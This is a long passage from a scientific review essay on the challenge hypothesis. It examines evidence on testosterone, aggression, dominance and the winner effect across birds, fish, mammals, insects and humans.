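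To explain why redstarts differ from song sparrows, *Life-history and hormonal control of aggression in black redstarts* suggests that a territorial dispute may not raise testosterone where territorial behaviour does not depend on it. In song sparrows, the rise seems to prolong the defence after the intruder has gone. Redstarts evidently manage without the rise, since they still respond more strongly to later intruders.

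### How many species respond

A common estimate is that only about a third of the bird species tested so far show the predicted rise. This estimate probably comes from *Social modulation of androgens in male birds* (2009), a review of comparative studies of the challenge hypothesis. Pappano and Beehner say, less precisely, that more than half of the species showed the expected seasonal rise but not the predicted response to an intrusion.

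The fraction is useful as a rough score, but it doesn't estimate how common the response is among birds in general. Researchers chose species that were convenient to catch, and they counted a tit and its close relative as two species even though they may share one evolutionary history. Some of the failures may also come from short intrusions or small samples. Even so, a prediction meant to hold for breeding males across the vertebrates should have held in more than a third of the bird species tested, since it came from research on birds.

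Small samples still make results hard to interpret. In *Testosterone dynamics of migratory birds during stopover*, Aispuro, Maggini and colleagues (2025) tested western subalpine warblers during a spring migration stopover in the Moroccan Sahara, where males defend temporary territories. After ten minutes of recorded song, seven territorial males had more testosterone than 71 males caught without a challenge, but the difference was not significant. The seven males' levels also did not differ significantly from those of seven others injected with GnRH.

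The results do not support the claim in Aispuro and colleagues' abstract that the intrusions raised testosterone to its physiological maximum. Seven birds are too few to distinguish a full response from none, and the researchers later call the question unresolved. Their prediction about crowding failed more clearly, because testosterone was lower, not higher, on days with more territorial males. They suggest that males at a crowded site have already settled their boundaries, which would fit the challenge hypothesis, but they came to this explanation after seeing the result.

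### Fish and geladas

Outside birds, the prediction is best supported in fish. Moore, Hernandez and Goymann (2019), in *Who rises to the challenge?*, pooled experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals in which males faced a challenge from another male. Bony fish often raised their androgens, while results in the other groups were mixed.

They explain this by how fish fathers live. In fish whose males care for the young, a female typically chooses a male that is already defending a nest. He then guards the nest against rivals, attracts mates and protects the eggs in the same place, using largely the same behaviour. Androgens could have come to promote all three, so a male that responds to a rival with more testosterone does not become a worse father.

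If this is right, the response to rivals is most reliable where the trade-off central to the original hypothesis is weakest. The explanation is plausible, but Moore and colleagues proposed it after finding that fish were different, and it applies only to fish with caring fathers. They call for measurements in species that differ in how much care fathers give, and for studies of how a rise in androgens after a fight affects later behaviour.

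Mammals are harder to summarize. Pappano and Beehner followed wild geladas, large grassland monkeys related to baboons, in the mountains of Ethiopia. A gelada leader holds a group of females and mates with them, while bachelors live in separate groups and can breed only by defeating a leader or joining his group as a subordinate. These fights decide a male's reproductive career, and the winner is usually obvious. Over six years, the researchers collected 2,730 fecal samples from 133 males and measured the breakdown products of testosterone in them.

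Most takeovers happen between February and June, so if males prepare for contests, leaders should have high testosterone in those months. Leaders did have more than bachelors over the whole year, but bachelors had more during the takeover season. Around individual takeovers, however, testosterone rose in both the attacking bachelors and the defending leaders, compared with the three months before the week of the takeover.

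Geladas therefore show the reverse of the blue tit pattern. Their testosterone responds to actual contests, but it does not rise seasonally in the defenders. Food may partly explain this. Most bird studies cover species whose contests coincide with plentiful food, whereas gelada takeovers peak at the end of the dry season, when food is scarcest. The contest result is some of the better evidence for the challenge hypothesis in a wild mammal. However, "the week of a takeover" includes the six days after the fight, so the samples cannot show how quickly testosterone rose or which part of the upheaval raised it.

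### Females instead of rivals

If rivals do not cause the spring peak in most birds, females are the obvious candidate. The 1990 hypothesis included them, but field researchers had mostly tested the part about rivals. Goymann and colleagues collected the scattered evidence on females. Male ring doves raise their testosterone when they are with females. Male white-crowned sparrows whose mates had estradiol implants, which keep a female receptive, had about twice as much testosterone as males with untreated mates. *Testosterone production in response to exogenous gonadotropin* (2017) reports that the presence of females rapidly changed male Gouldian finches' testosterone and how strongly the males responded to GnRH.

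Goymann and colleagues could compare the effects of rivals and females with the full seasonal rise in testosterone for only two species. In white-crowned sparrows, the two effects together nearly equalled that rise. In red-winged blackbirds, the effect of females was about as large as the seasonal rise, and rivals slightly lowered testosterone. In starlings, a nest box alone raised a male's testosterone about as much as a nest box with a female or a male competitor.

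In some species, social contact may even keep testosterone low. Captive birds usually have less testosterone than wild ones, but male Siberian stonechats caged alone, out of sight of other stonechats, had more than free-living males, whose levels were often too low to detect. These were unpublished data from one institute, but together with the falls in blue tits and great tits, they count against the idea that social contact can only raise testosterone.

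Twelve years later, Goymann, Moore and Oliveira (2019) revised the hypothesis in light of this evidence. In *Challenge Hypothesis 2.0*, they conclude that experiments on birds offer limited support for the idea that challenges from other males raise androgens. They keep the trade-off between mating and parenting but propose that interactions with females matter more than interactions with males in rapidly changing testosterone. Moore and colleagues similarly argue that, in vertebrates other than fish, a rise makes sense only when it directly improves a male's reproductive success, so it should follow a chance to mate more than a threat from a rival.

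The revised hypothesis fits the bird data better than the original did, but it was built on those data, so it still needs to be tested in animals outside that data set. Such tests are difficult because rivals and fertile females tend to appear together. A male who fights in May is often near a female, and researchers who record only the fight will attribute any effect she had on his testosterone to the rival.

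Cerda-Molina, Borráz-León and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Challenge Hypothesis in Stumptail Macaque Males*, observed seven adult males in a captive group in Mexico City for 20 months and compared their behaviour with testosterone levels in 700 samples of their droppings. During periods of mating, the high- and middle-ranking males attacked other males more and had more testosterone. But testosterone did not predict how much a male attacked other males. It was linked to mating, as expected under the revised hypothesis.

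However, the macaque results do not refute the original 1990 hypothesis. It predicts no link between testosterone and aggression while a hierarchy is stable, and the same two males held the top ranks throughout the study. Cerda-Molina and colleagues call their findings partial support for the hypothesis, but a study of seven males in one enclosure could not settle the question.

The gelada results are harder to reconcile with the revision. A bachelor who takes over a group gains females, so the rise in his testosterone could come from mating. The leaders' rise is harder to attribute to mating, because the analysis included only successful takeovers, so all of these leaders lost their positions. A fight with a rival remains the more natural explanation for their rise.

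Later in 2019, Wingfield and colleagues, in a paper signed by three of the four people who wrote the 1990 paper, also accepted that the challenge hypothesis in its original form is simplistic. They defend it on the grounds that testing it produced other concepts on which the study of hormones in wild animals now depends. They are right about its influence, but this does not support the prediction about rivals, and they do not claim that it does.

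The evidence for differences between species has held up better than the evidence for a response to a rival. *Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences* reports averages of 4.7 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre for male pectoral sandpipers and 2.4 for male red phalaropes. Female phalaropes, which compete for males, had about twice as much as female sandpipers, although this difference just missed statistical significance.

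The comparison is more trustworthy than most because one laboratory measured both species. When other researchers sent identical samples to 19 expert laboratories, differences between the laboratories accounted for 80% of the variation in the results. This is a serious problem for any comparison of testosterone levels taken from published studies.

The GnRH test on these shorebirds covered 24 sandpipers (11 male) and 28 phalaropes (17 male). Males of the two species responded about equally, but with so few males the test could have missed a moderate difference. None of the birds faced a staged intruder, so the experiment does not show whether either species responds to a rival.

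## How testosterone after a won fight changes later fights

When testosterone rises during a territorial contest, the resident has usually attacked already, so the rise comes too late to start the fight. In song sparrows, it seems to keep a male patrolling for the next day. In some rodents, it also makes a male that has won more likely to win again days later.

The winner effect is an increase in an animal's chance of winning a fight because it has won earlier ones. It occurs in fish, reptiles, birds, insects and mammals. Repeated wins that are due only to larger size don't count. Rieger, Fuxjager and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Plasticity in the Form of Winner and Loser Effects*, attribute the effect mostly to a greater willingness to fight rather than greater speed or strength. It can also affect rank. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly assigned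 green swordtail fish to win or lose fights. The winners were then more likely to become dominant in a new hierarchy, and the losers were more likely to rank low.

In the winner effect, winning a fight changes how an animal competes later, and testosterone helps produce the change. It is the best-studied case of testosterone contributing to learning about dominance. Most of the evidence for testosterone's role comes from one laboratory, Catherine Marler's at the University of Wisconsin, and one species, the California mouse, whose monogamous pairs defend territories all year.

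### Rigging the first fights

Animals that have won fights tend to be better fighters already, so their later wins don't show that winning changed them. Oyegbile and Marler (2005), in *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 40 males to win zero, one, two or three fights, with ten males in each group. They rigged the fights by having each male fight in his home cage against a smaller, mildly sedated opponent that had lost before. On days when a male was not due a win, the researchers only handled him. The males weighed about 42 grams, and two days after the last session each faced a fully alert opponent that was about six grams heavier and had won a fight the day before.

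Judging from the sample sizes in the reported statistics, three of the ten inexperienced males won this test, compared with 23 of the 30 males with one to three earlier wins. Only the group with three wins differed clearly from the inexperienced males, but with ten males per group, the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of one or two wins.

Among the male mice that won the test, those with more earlier wins attacked sooner but made fewer attacks in total, and their opponents froze sooner. All the opponents had been through the same preparation, so the residents must have been doing something different. Oyegbile and Marler suspect postures, calls or scents. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a paper on cockroaches, gives two general explanations of the winner effect. Either the winner comes to rate its own fighting ability more highly,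 or it gives off a signal that discourages rivals. The mice could be doing both. Counting only attacks would have ranked the most successful males as the least aggressive, which is a good reason to measure dominance separately from aggression.

Oyegbile and Marler took blood 45 minutes after the test. The winners had more testosterone than males that had not fought, and the level was highest in those with three earlier wins. Corticosterone did not differ. These measurements cannot show that testosterone caused the winner effect, because they were taken after the fight it would have had to influence. The researchers also left the losers out of the hormone analysis, so the rise could have come from fighting rather than from winning. A study of another rodent, *Winning agonistic encounters increases testosterone and androgen receptor expression in Syrian hamsters*, did compare winners with losers.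 Testosterone rose within 15 minutes in the males that became dominant and did not change in the subordinates.

### Separating the win from the pulse

To find out what the testosterone pulse does, researchers have to control it. *What can animal research tell us about the link between androgens* (Fuxjager, Trainor and Marler, 2017) describes the natural pulse in California mice as a rise to about three to five times the baseline that lasts roughly ten minutes. An injection of fast-acting testosterone half an hour after a fight imitates this pulse, with a peak at 45 minutes. In a 2004 experiment it reviews, researchers castrated males and gave them implants that held testosterone at a normal resting level, so that the mice could not produce a pulse of their own. Males injected with testosterone after a fight were more aggressive in tests days later than those injected with saline.

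Gleason, Fuxjager and colleagues (2009), in *Testosterone release and social context*, studied the effect of winning in three groups of ten males with intact testes. One group had three wins and another had three handling sessions, each followed by testosterone. The controls had handling and saline. Testosterone 45 minutes after these sessions averaged 7.5, 6.1 and 3.4 nanograms per millilitre, respectively. Males that had both wins and testosterone won the test fight more often than the controls. The p value for this comparison (0.0031) fits only two results. Either ten of the ten males with both won, against three controls, or seven did, against none. Males that had testosterone without wins did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. No group had wins without testosterone, so the experiment could not show what winning does alone.

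Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011) added that group in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*. They used 65 castrated males with implants and again tested them against heavier opponents that had recently won.

| Three training sessions | Injection after each | Males | Success in the test fight | Attacked sooner than controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
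| Wins | Testosterone | 18 | Highest | Yes |
| Wins | Saline | 14 | Intermediate | No |
| Handling | Testosterone | 17 | Intermediate | Yes |
| Handling (controls) | Saline | 16 | Lowest | – |

The researchers showed the win rates in a graph but did not print the numbers. *Winning To Win* (2015), an article in the student newspaper Swarthmore Phoenix, reports a 100% win rate for the males with both wins and testosterone. If that is right, the reported significance levels imply that at most about two thirds of the males in either intermediate group won. A student newspaper is a weak source for the number, but the order of the groups does not depend on it.

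The full winner effect therefore required both the victories and the testosterone pulses, though each had some effect without the other. The pulse must do more than reinforce what a male learns from winning, because an injection without a victory also raised his chances in his next fight. Part of its effect may be to make him quicker to attack. Testosterone shortened the delay before the first attack whether or not a male had won before, while winning alone did not. This also helps explain why winning without a pulse had seemed to have no effect in the 2004 experiment, which measured later aggression rather than who won.

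Speed of attack cannot be the whole explanation either. Males with both wins and testosterone won more often than males with testosterone alone, but the two groups did not differ on any of the researchers' four measures of fighting. The advantage must have come from something the experiment did not record.

### Where the fight takes place

In California mice, the effect of winning a fight appears to depend on where the fight happens. Fuxjager and Marler tested this in *How and why the winner effect forms* (2009), and the 2017 review by Fuxjager and colleagues summarizes the result. Males that won three fights in their home cages became more likely to win again, and their testosterone rose after a win. Males that won three fights in unfamiliar cages showed neither change. This makes some sense for a territorial animal, since a male gains more from defending his own territory than from fighting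 over a place he is passing through.

No testosterone pulse follows wins away from home, but that cannot be the only reason these wins fail to improve a male's results in later fights. In the 2011 experiment, males that won at home without a pulse still did better than controls. If the missing pulse were the only difference, wins away from home should have had a partial effect too. The place of the fight seems to matter in some further way.

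After home wins, California mice have more cells with androgen receptors in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, which belong to the brain's reward system, and in part of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which is involved in social behaviour. After wins in unfamiliar cages, the number rises only in the bed nucleus. More receptors would make the reward system more sensitive to the next pulse of testosterone, so each home win could increase the effect of the one after it. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation between receptors and winning. Blocking the increase in receptors would be a better test.

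### Giving the pulse to a species that lacks it

The white-footed mouse is a close relative of the California mouse, but it is promiscuous and much less territorial. Its testosterone does not rise after a win, and past wins do little or nothing to help it win later fights. *Species differences in the winner effect disappear in response to post-victory testosterone* (2011) reports that male white-footed mice developed a strong and lasting winner effect when researchers injected them with testosterone after their victories to imitate the California mouse's pulse. The effect was similar in kind to the one California mice develop naturally.

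This is some of the best evidence that testosterone can be sufficient to change dominance, because a brief rise after victories that would otherwise have had little effect changed the outcome of later fights. The result also suggests how the two species could have come to differ. White-footed mice seem to have everything needed for a winner effect except the hormonal response that triggers it, so natural selection could have added or removed the effect by changing when the testes release testosterone, without restructuring the brain.

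But the pulse was sufficient only in an animal that already had the receptors, the circuits and a readiness to fight. The males had to win their early fights to receive the injections, so they were already willing to attack an intruder. The result does not show that testosterone would make an animal without that tendency compete. It also does not rule out a natural pulse in white-footed mice. Marler and Trainor point out in *The challenge hypothesis revisited* that one might appear under other conditions, such as when a female is present.

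The evidence that a pulse is necessary is weaker in other animals than in these mice. Gleason and colleagues cite a study of a cichlid fish in which the winner effect did depend on the rise in androgens after a fight, but only fish that had won were included, so they may have been better fighters to begin with. Hirschenhauser, Gahr and Goymann (2013) staged fights between male Japanese quail and found that an audience of familiar birds affected both the testosterone response and the fighters' later success. When familiar birds were watching, testosterone rose after the fight in winners but not in losers. Hirschenhauser and colleagues say testosterone's role in the winner effect is still unclear, partly because changes in the hormone do not always match the result of a fight. In guinea pigs, for example, it rose more in residents than in intruders, whichever of them won.

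Crickets have a winner effect without any testosterone. It depends on octopamine, a chemical messenger in insects, according to *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*. The effect did not require an actual fight. The researchers paired inexperienced males twice with a beaten rival that retreated at once. When two of these males then met, they fought for a median of 10 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for two crickets with no such experience. Animals can evidently learn from winning through quite different chemicals, and in some vertebrates testosterone is the chemical, or one of them.

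### From testosterone to reward

In the 2004 experiment, some California mice received a drug that blocks aromatase, the enzyme that converts testosterone into estradiol. Testosterone injections after a fight still made these mice more aggressive in later fights, which suggests that testosterone acts through the androgen receptor. The evidence for this is indirect, because it rests on ruling out conversion to estradiol, and the researchers measured aggression rather than winning. The drug also raised the mice's baseline aggression. Estrogens may therefore control a male California mouse's baseline aggression, and androgens how much a fight changes it.

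Dopamine is also involved. Neurons release it when an animal meets or expects a reward, and it helps the animal learn which actions to repeat (a later section compares this with how AI systems learn from reward). In a 2015 experiment by Becker and Marler, male California mice given a dopamine blocker after winning did not develop a strong winner effect. They still fought, so the drug had not simply made them passive. These males had their own testosterone pulses, so a pulse does not seem to be enough to produce a strong winner effect when dopamine is blocked.

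If testosterone works through the reward system, animals should find it rewarding, and in several tests they do. In a place-preference test, an animal receives a drug in one chamber and a neutral injection in another. If it later spends more time where it received the drug, the drug was probably rewarding. Rats, house mice and California mice all come to prefer the chamber where they received testosterone. Hamsters will also give themselves testosterone, by drinking it or by working for infusions into a vein or the brain.

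*Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference* reports that the preference also appears in the wild. Male California mice given three testosterone injections at their nests spent more time there than males given a placebo, and the change lasted for days after the hormone had returned to baseline. The males' mates spent less time at the nest, though the pairs produced more calls. A pulse after a home win may thus strengthen a male's preference for the place where he won, which would help him keep a territory even if it didn't improve his fighting.

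Pair-bonding changes which places testosterone makes males prefer. Marler and Trainor describe an experiment in which males lived in a middle chamber with an unfamiliar chamber on either side. Unpaired males came to prefer an unfamiliar chamber where they had received testosterone, but testosterone did not make them prefer the middle chamber. Paired males came to prefer the middle chamber, where they had lived with their mates. An unpaired male may need to find a territory, while a paired male already has one to keep. A pulse of testosterone also made unpaired males more likely to approach an unfamiliar male rather than an unfamiliar female, but it did not have this effect on paired males.

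Fighting is rewarding in its own right. Rieger and colleagues describe mice that learned to choose the arm of a maze that held a submissive male, and ran faster to reach him. Others came to prefer a compartment in which they had beaten a rival. But the direct evidence that testosterone makes winning feel good, and so leads winners to seek more fights, is poor. The 2017 review cites a study of Long-Evans rats in which testosterone did not increase the motivation to fight, and in some species the reward system has few androgen receptors. The review suggests that such animals lack the winning experience that makes the reward system sensitive to androgens. Giving the rats a series of home wins first could test this. Marler and Trainor also mention unpublished results in which acquiring a place preference did not increase a California mouse's motivation to approach another male, so the preference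 and the aggression may be separate effects of the same testosterone pulse.

### A signal shared with mating and defence

A male's testosterone also rises when he meets a female. In mice and rats, according to Gleason and colleagues, the rise begins within ten minutes, peaks after 20 to 30 and is over within 80. The scent of a female's urine alone can cause it. Male house mice also have pulses of about the same size and length without any detectable trigger. *Are testosterone pulses a physiological mechanism for expanding activity beyond territories?* notes that male California mice respond to encounters with both sexes.

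A testosterone pulse is therefore not a specific signal that a male has just beaten a rival. If he learns different things from a fight and from a courtship, the difference must come from what else he perceives at the time, such as where he is and who is in front of him. Testosterone also supports behaviour that has little to do with rivals. Castrated California mouse fathers huddle with and groom their young less, and replacement testosterone restores this care. Hearing a crying infant can raise men's testosterone if they cannot go to the infant, a response that Marler and Trainor connect with defending offspring.

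The hypothalamic cells that trigger attacks, described in the opening section, are not specific to dominance either. When researchers activated them, male mice attacked females as well as other males, and an attack on a potential mate is unlikely to be an attempt to gain rank. These cells seem to control whether and how readily an animal attacks, while its surroundings and experience determine whether the attack serves to win a territory, protect young or hold a position over others.

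Nobody has yet shown whether or how a testosterone pulse after a win changes these cells. Marler and Trainor note that most research on the hypothalamus and the amygdala concerns the intensity of aggression rather than other parts of territorial behaviour. They add that, in mice, researchers can separate the circuits that set the intensity of an attack from those that make fighting rewarding. The winner effect could work through the reward circuits and leave the attack cells mostly unchanged. That would fit the finding that castration does not make male California mice less aggressive. They don't need testosterone from the testes to fight, but a pulse of it after a win changes how they fare in the next contest.

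## Dominance and aggression without testosterone

The California mice show that a hormone can affect dominance without being necessary for fighting. Whether testosterone is necessary, the first of the three questions in the opening section, therefore has to be tested separately. The white-footed mouse experiment added testosterone to test whether it was sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, biologists look for animals that compete hard with almost no testosterone, or they remove the hormone or block its effects and see what behavior remains.

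### Song sparrows in autumn

Song sparrows in the Pacific Northwest do not migrate, and the males defend territories all year except during a short moult. Quintana, Jalabert and colleagues (2021) write in *Neuroendocrine Mechanisms Underlying Non-breeding Aggression* that young males that gain a territory in their first autumn survive the winter better than those that don't. By autumn their testes have almost shut down. Newman and Soma (2011), in *Aggressive interactions differentially modulate local and systemic levels of corticosterone and DHEA*, measured testes of about one cubic millimetre in late autumn, when testosterone in the blood is too low to detect.

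This makes little difference to how a male treats an intruder. Jalabert, Liu and Soma (2025), in *Estrogen profiling in blood and brain*, placed a live decoy and played recorded song for ten minutes on the territories of ten males in May and ten in November. The spring males averaged 30 songs and 25 flights, and the autumn males 28 songs and 34 flights. None of the five measures of aggression differed significantly between the seasons.

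Wingfield reports that castrated males also responded to intruders in autumn, so males don't need even traces of testosterone from their shrunken testes to defend a winter territory. Without this testosterone, though, they stop patrolling soon after the intruder has gone. The result doesn't extend to spring, because castration in autumn removes testes that had already stopped working.

### Steroids made in the brain

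Sex steroids could still be involved if the birds make them somewhere other than the testes. In *Combined aromatase inhibitor and antiandrogen treatment decreases territorial aggression*, Soma (1999) gave wild song sparrows one drug that blocked the androgen receptor and another that blocked aromatase, outside the breeding season. The birds became less aggressive. Quintana and colleagues review later experiments that tested the drugs separately. Blocking the androgen receptor had no effect on aggression, whereas blocking aromatase reduced it and estradiol restored it.

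Estradiol therefore seems to support winter aggression, although neither estradiol nor the testosterone it is made from is measurable in the blood. The usual explanation, set out in Pradhan (2010), is that enzymes in the brain convert dehydroepiandrosterone (DHEA), a steroid that does not itself act on the classical androgen or estrogen receptors, into hormones that do. One enzyme turns DHEA into androstenedione, a second turns androstenedione into testosterone, and aromatase turns testosterone into estradiol. A male could then have sex steroids in the parts of the brain that control aggression without the harmful effects of high testosterone throughout his body in winter.

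Several findings support this account. DHEA treatment increased territorial singing, and *Dehydroepiandrosterone Heightens Aggression and Increases Androgen Receptor and Aromatase mRNA Expression* reports more aggression in males treated for 14 days outside the breeding season. A staged intrusion also speeds up the enzyme that converts DHEA into androstenedione. Newman and Soma found that 30 minutes with an intruder raised DHEA in blood from the jugular vein, which drains the brain, but not in blood from the wing. They found no rise in brain tissue.

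This account is now in serious doubt. Jalabert and colleagues have since used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules more specifically than the antibody-based tests in the earlier work, and found no DHEA in this species. The older tests may have detected a different molecule. The treatment experiments still show that the birds respond to DHEA, but not that they normally rely on it. Jalabert and colleagues suggest progesterone as the starting material instead, since they found it in both blood and brain.

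The brain seems to make androgens during a winter fight, whatever the precursor. *An Aggressive Interaction Rapidly Increases Brain Androgens in a Male Songbird* (2024) reports that ten minutes with an intruder raised testosterone and androstenedione in several brain regions that regulate social behaviour, while both stayed undetectable in the blood. In the breeding season, the same intrusion had no rapid effect on androgens in the brain or blood.

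The last step, from testosterone to estradiol, is harder to confirm. In the 2025 study, Jalabert and colleagues used a test that can measure as little as 0.05 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of estradiol in a sample. They found no estrogen in blood or ten brain regions outside the breeding season, with or without an intruder. They may have sampled too early or too late, or the brain may immediately convert estradiol into forms the test does not cover. No one has yet detected the brain making estradiol during a winter fight, but the blocking experiments are still good evidence that estrogen is involved, because replacing estradiol reversed the drug's effect.

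The same pattern appears in the banded knifefish, an electric fish from Uruguay in which both sexes also defend territories and fight outside the breeding season. Two fish in a tank settle their ranks in under three minutes, and size is the only known predictor of which one wins. Quintana and colleagues report that removing the gonads changed neither the fighting nor the outcome, and blocking the androgen receptor had no effect, but blocking aromatase reduced aggression. This is more direct evidence about dominance than the sparrow work, which measures how a bird treats an intruder rather than which of two animals gives way.

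Drug experiments can also produce results that are hard to interpret. *Control of social status by sex steroids* reports that estradiol injections made both dominant and subordinate males of an African cichlid fish more aggressive. A drug that blocks estrogen receptors also made subordinates more aggressive, though it should have had the opposite effect.

### Blocking both routes

If estradiol made in the brain replaces testosterone from the testes, blocking both the androgen receptor and aromatase should reduce aggression wherever sex steroids support it, but in some birds it does not. *Life-history and hormonal control of aggression in black redstarts* compiles these experiments and adds another. The table gives the results for four species in which researchers blocked both.

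| Species | Season | Days of treatment when tested | Effect on territorial aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song sparrow | Non-breeding | 7 | None |
| Song sparrow | Non-breeding | 30 | Less song, slower approach, fewer flights |
| Rufous-collared sparrow | Breeding | 7–13 | None |
| Spotted antbird (captive) | Breeding | 8 | Reduced |
| Spotted antbird (captive) | Non-breeding | 8 | None |
| Black redstart | Breeding | 3 and 10 | No overall reduction, but changes in song |

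In the rufous-collared sparrow, a Central and South American relative of the song sparrow, breeding males given both drugs sang, approached and flew at an intruder as much as untreated males did, and they kept their territories. This is stronger evidence than the autumn castrations that territorial aggression doesn't require testosterone, because these males were tested in the breeding season, when testosterone should matter most.

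However, the song sparrows' aggression had not changed after 7 days on both drugs but was clearly lower after 30. The rufous-collared sparrows were on the drugs for 13 days at most, so the experiment could have missed a slow effect. Spotted antbirds responded within 8 days during breeding, which makes a slow effect less likely but doesn't rule it out in another species.

The redstart experiment partly avoids this problem because the drugs changed the birds' song. Ten males received both drugs and ten received a placebo. The treated males spent about as much time near the decoy as the others, and the only three males that attacked it were treated. But after the intrusion, the treated males sang parts of their song over a narrower range of frequencies, as yearling males do. All 20 kept their territories for the three weeks or so that the drugs were active, and 17 still held them in autumn.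 Testosterone in redstarts may therefore mainly affect the part of the display that females listen to, while something else controls the defence itself.

The antbirds are hard to fit into the song sparrow account. *Seasonal variation in the endocrine regulation of aggressive behavior* reports that wild antbirds of both sexes were as aggressive outside the breeding season as during it. Both sexes also had more DHEA outside the breeding season, as one would expect if it replaced testosterone from the gonads. But blocking both routes at that time of year did not make captive antbirds less aggressive.

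### Females that fight and females that rule

In a few bird species, the females compete for mates and the males care for the young. *Androgen-armoured amazons* (Goymann, 2023) reports that males have more testosterone than females in every such species studied in the wild, although early researchers expected the opposite.

Goymann compared two related cuckoos that live side by side in Tanzania. Female black coucals are 70% larger than males, defend large territories and mate with up to five males, each of which raises a brood alone. White-browed coucals live in pairs and raise their young together. Female black coucals averaged about 250 picograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood and female white-browed coucals about 120. The same laboratory measured both, but female black coucals' higher testosterone could be a result of how they live, perhaps of frequent mating, rather than its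 cause.

Sensitivity to testosterone may matter as much as the amount. Female black coucals have more androgen receptors than males in a brain region involved in aggression, so a smaller amount of testosterone could have a large effect there. Goymann suggests this would let a female compete without the harm that male levels of testosterone might do to her breeding. The idea is reasonable, but when researchers blocked both the androgen receptor and aromatase in wild female coucals, the birds were just as aggressive towards a decoy.

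Progesterone has better experimental support in these birds. In female black coucals, progesterone falls during a staged intrusion while testosterone does not rise, and progesterone implants make the females less aggressive. Smiley and colleagues report that testosterone does not rise after a social challenge in females of most bird species tested, though in some female songbirds both testosterone and aggression are high early in the breeding season.

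Spotted hyenas are the best-known mammals in which females outrank males. The females also have an enlarged clitoris that looks like a penis. Adult females have less testosterone than the adult males that join their clan from elsewhere, although biologists long suspected that unusually high testosterone explained both their dominance and their anatomy. Wingfield cites a 2003 study by Goymann, East and Hofer, which found that defending females predicted a male's androgen levels but social status did not.

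Exposure to androgens before birth is a more plausible hormonal explanation for the female hyenas. Their ovaries make a lot of androstenedione, and during pregnancy the placenta converts some of it into testosterone, which reaches the fetuses. In a wild population in Kenya, cubs were more aggressive if their mothers had higher androgen levels late in pregnancy. That is only a correlation, and high-ranking mothers also give their cubs other advantages. A cub comes to rank just below its mother largely because she and her allies support it in disputes. Allies also matter in disputes between adults, and a male that has just joined a clan has few. So a female's rank depends partly on her allies' support, which her own testosterone does not explain.

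### Juvenile hormone in wasps

Paper wasps fight over rank without testosterone. In spring, several females may start a nest together and fight until one becomes the main egg-layer and the others become workers. The hormone involved is juvenile hormone, a non-steroid that insects make in a pair of glands near the brain and that also controls how larvae develop. *The role of juvenile hormone in dominance behavior* (Kelstrup, Hartfelder and colleagues, 2014) reports that it drives both aggression and ovary growth in competing females. If the queen disappears, the workers that fight to inherit the nest have raised juvenile hormone levels, according to *Reproductive status endocrine physiology*.

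The response to juvenile hormone also depends on a female's condition. Tibbetts (2009), in *Condition-dependent response to juvenile hormone and the evolution of cooperation*, gave the hormone to females of one paper wasp species, and only the large, high-quality ones became more dominant and more fertile. A small female has little to gain from starting fights she will lose. In burying beetles, which raise their young on a carcass, Scott's *Resource defense and juvenile hormone* found that a beetle's juvenile hormone rises when an intruder challenges it for its carcass. This is closer to the response that field biologists looked for in birds.

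*The challenge hypothesis across taxa* (2014), a review of insects and vertebrates, argues that these responses match the main predictions of the challenge hypothesis. In both groups, a hormone rises when rank or breeding is in dispute and makes the animal put more effort into competing and reproducing. Keeping the hormone high harms the animal in several ways, including shortening its life, so the animal does better to raise it only when needed.

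Juvenile hormone and testosterone are unrelated molecules, so insects and vertebrates probably evolved this arrangement separately. Both groups had to solve the problem of when to spend effort on competition, and different chemicals can solve it. Testosterone's structure does not make it uniquely suited to the task, since any molecule could do it if the body released it at the right times and the relevant cells responded to it. This is better evidence about how animals time and adjust their competition than about where the wish to win comes from, because both hormones act on animals that already compete.

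Some insects have also lost or reversed the link. Kelstrup and colleagues studied *Synoeca surinama*, a tropical wasp whose queens assert dominance by bending the abdomen sideways as if to sting. When the researchers removed the queens, young females began to make this display, and they had more juvenile hormone than females that kept working. But experiments that manipulated the hormone showed that the display did not require it. In some queenless ants, high-ranking workers have little juvenile hormone, and raising it makes the top worker lose her reproductive status, according to *Diversity of Insect Sesquiterpenoid Regulation*. *Juvenile hormone signaling and social complexity in the Hymenoptera* (Shalem, Goldberg and Bloch, 2025) notes that in adult honey bees, the hormone regulates which jobs workers do at which age and has no role in fertility.

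### Men with little testosterone

Doctors often treat advanced prostate cancer by stopping the testes from making testosterone, which helps the tumour grow. The usual drugs act on the GnRH system and lower testosterone to about the same level as surgical castration does. Most men lose much of their sexual desire, and many lose muscle and energy. If the desire for status depended on adult testosterone in the same way, these men should also lose interest in rank and influence.

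There is no good evidence that they do, but little good evidence either way. Studies of these patients have concentrated on sex, mood, memory and physical health, and have seldom measured how much they want to lead or win. The patients are also mostly old and seriously ill, and they know what treatment they are receiving. If a man gives up the chairmanship of his company, he may be tired or afraid of dying, and if he keeps it, he may be following the habits of forty years. Short trials in healthy volunteers avoid the effects of illness, but a few months may be too short to change what a person wants from life.

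Eunuchs lived without working testes for decades, and some held great power. Bagoas, a minister in the Persian empire in the fourth century BC, is said to have poisoned two kings. Narses commanded the Byzantine army that defeated the Ostrogoths in Italy in 552. In the 1620s Wei Zhongxian dominated the Chinese court and had his opponents tortured and killed.

These men do not show how eunuchs in general behaved, because historians recorded the few who rose to power and not the thousands who worked as servants. Rulers also preferred eunuchs for high office because they could not found a rival dynasty, so a eunuch might have needed less ambition than another man to gain power. Most of the chroniclers were also hostile. But one genuine case of a person without testosterone seeking power would show that testosterone is not necessary for it, however selective the records are. It is hard to believe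 that Wei Zhongxian, or Bagoas if the story is true, had no wish to dominate.

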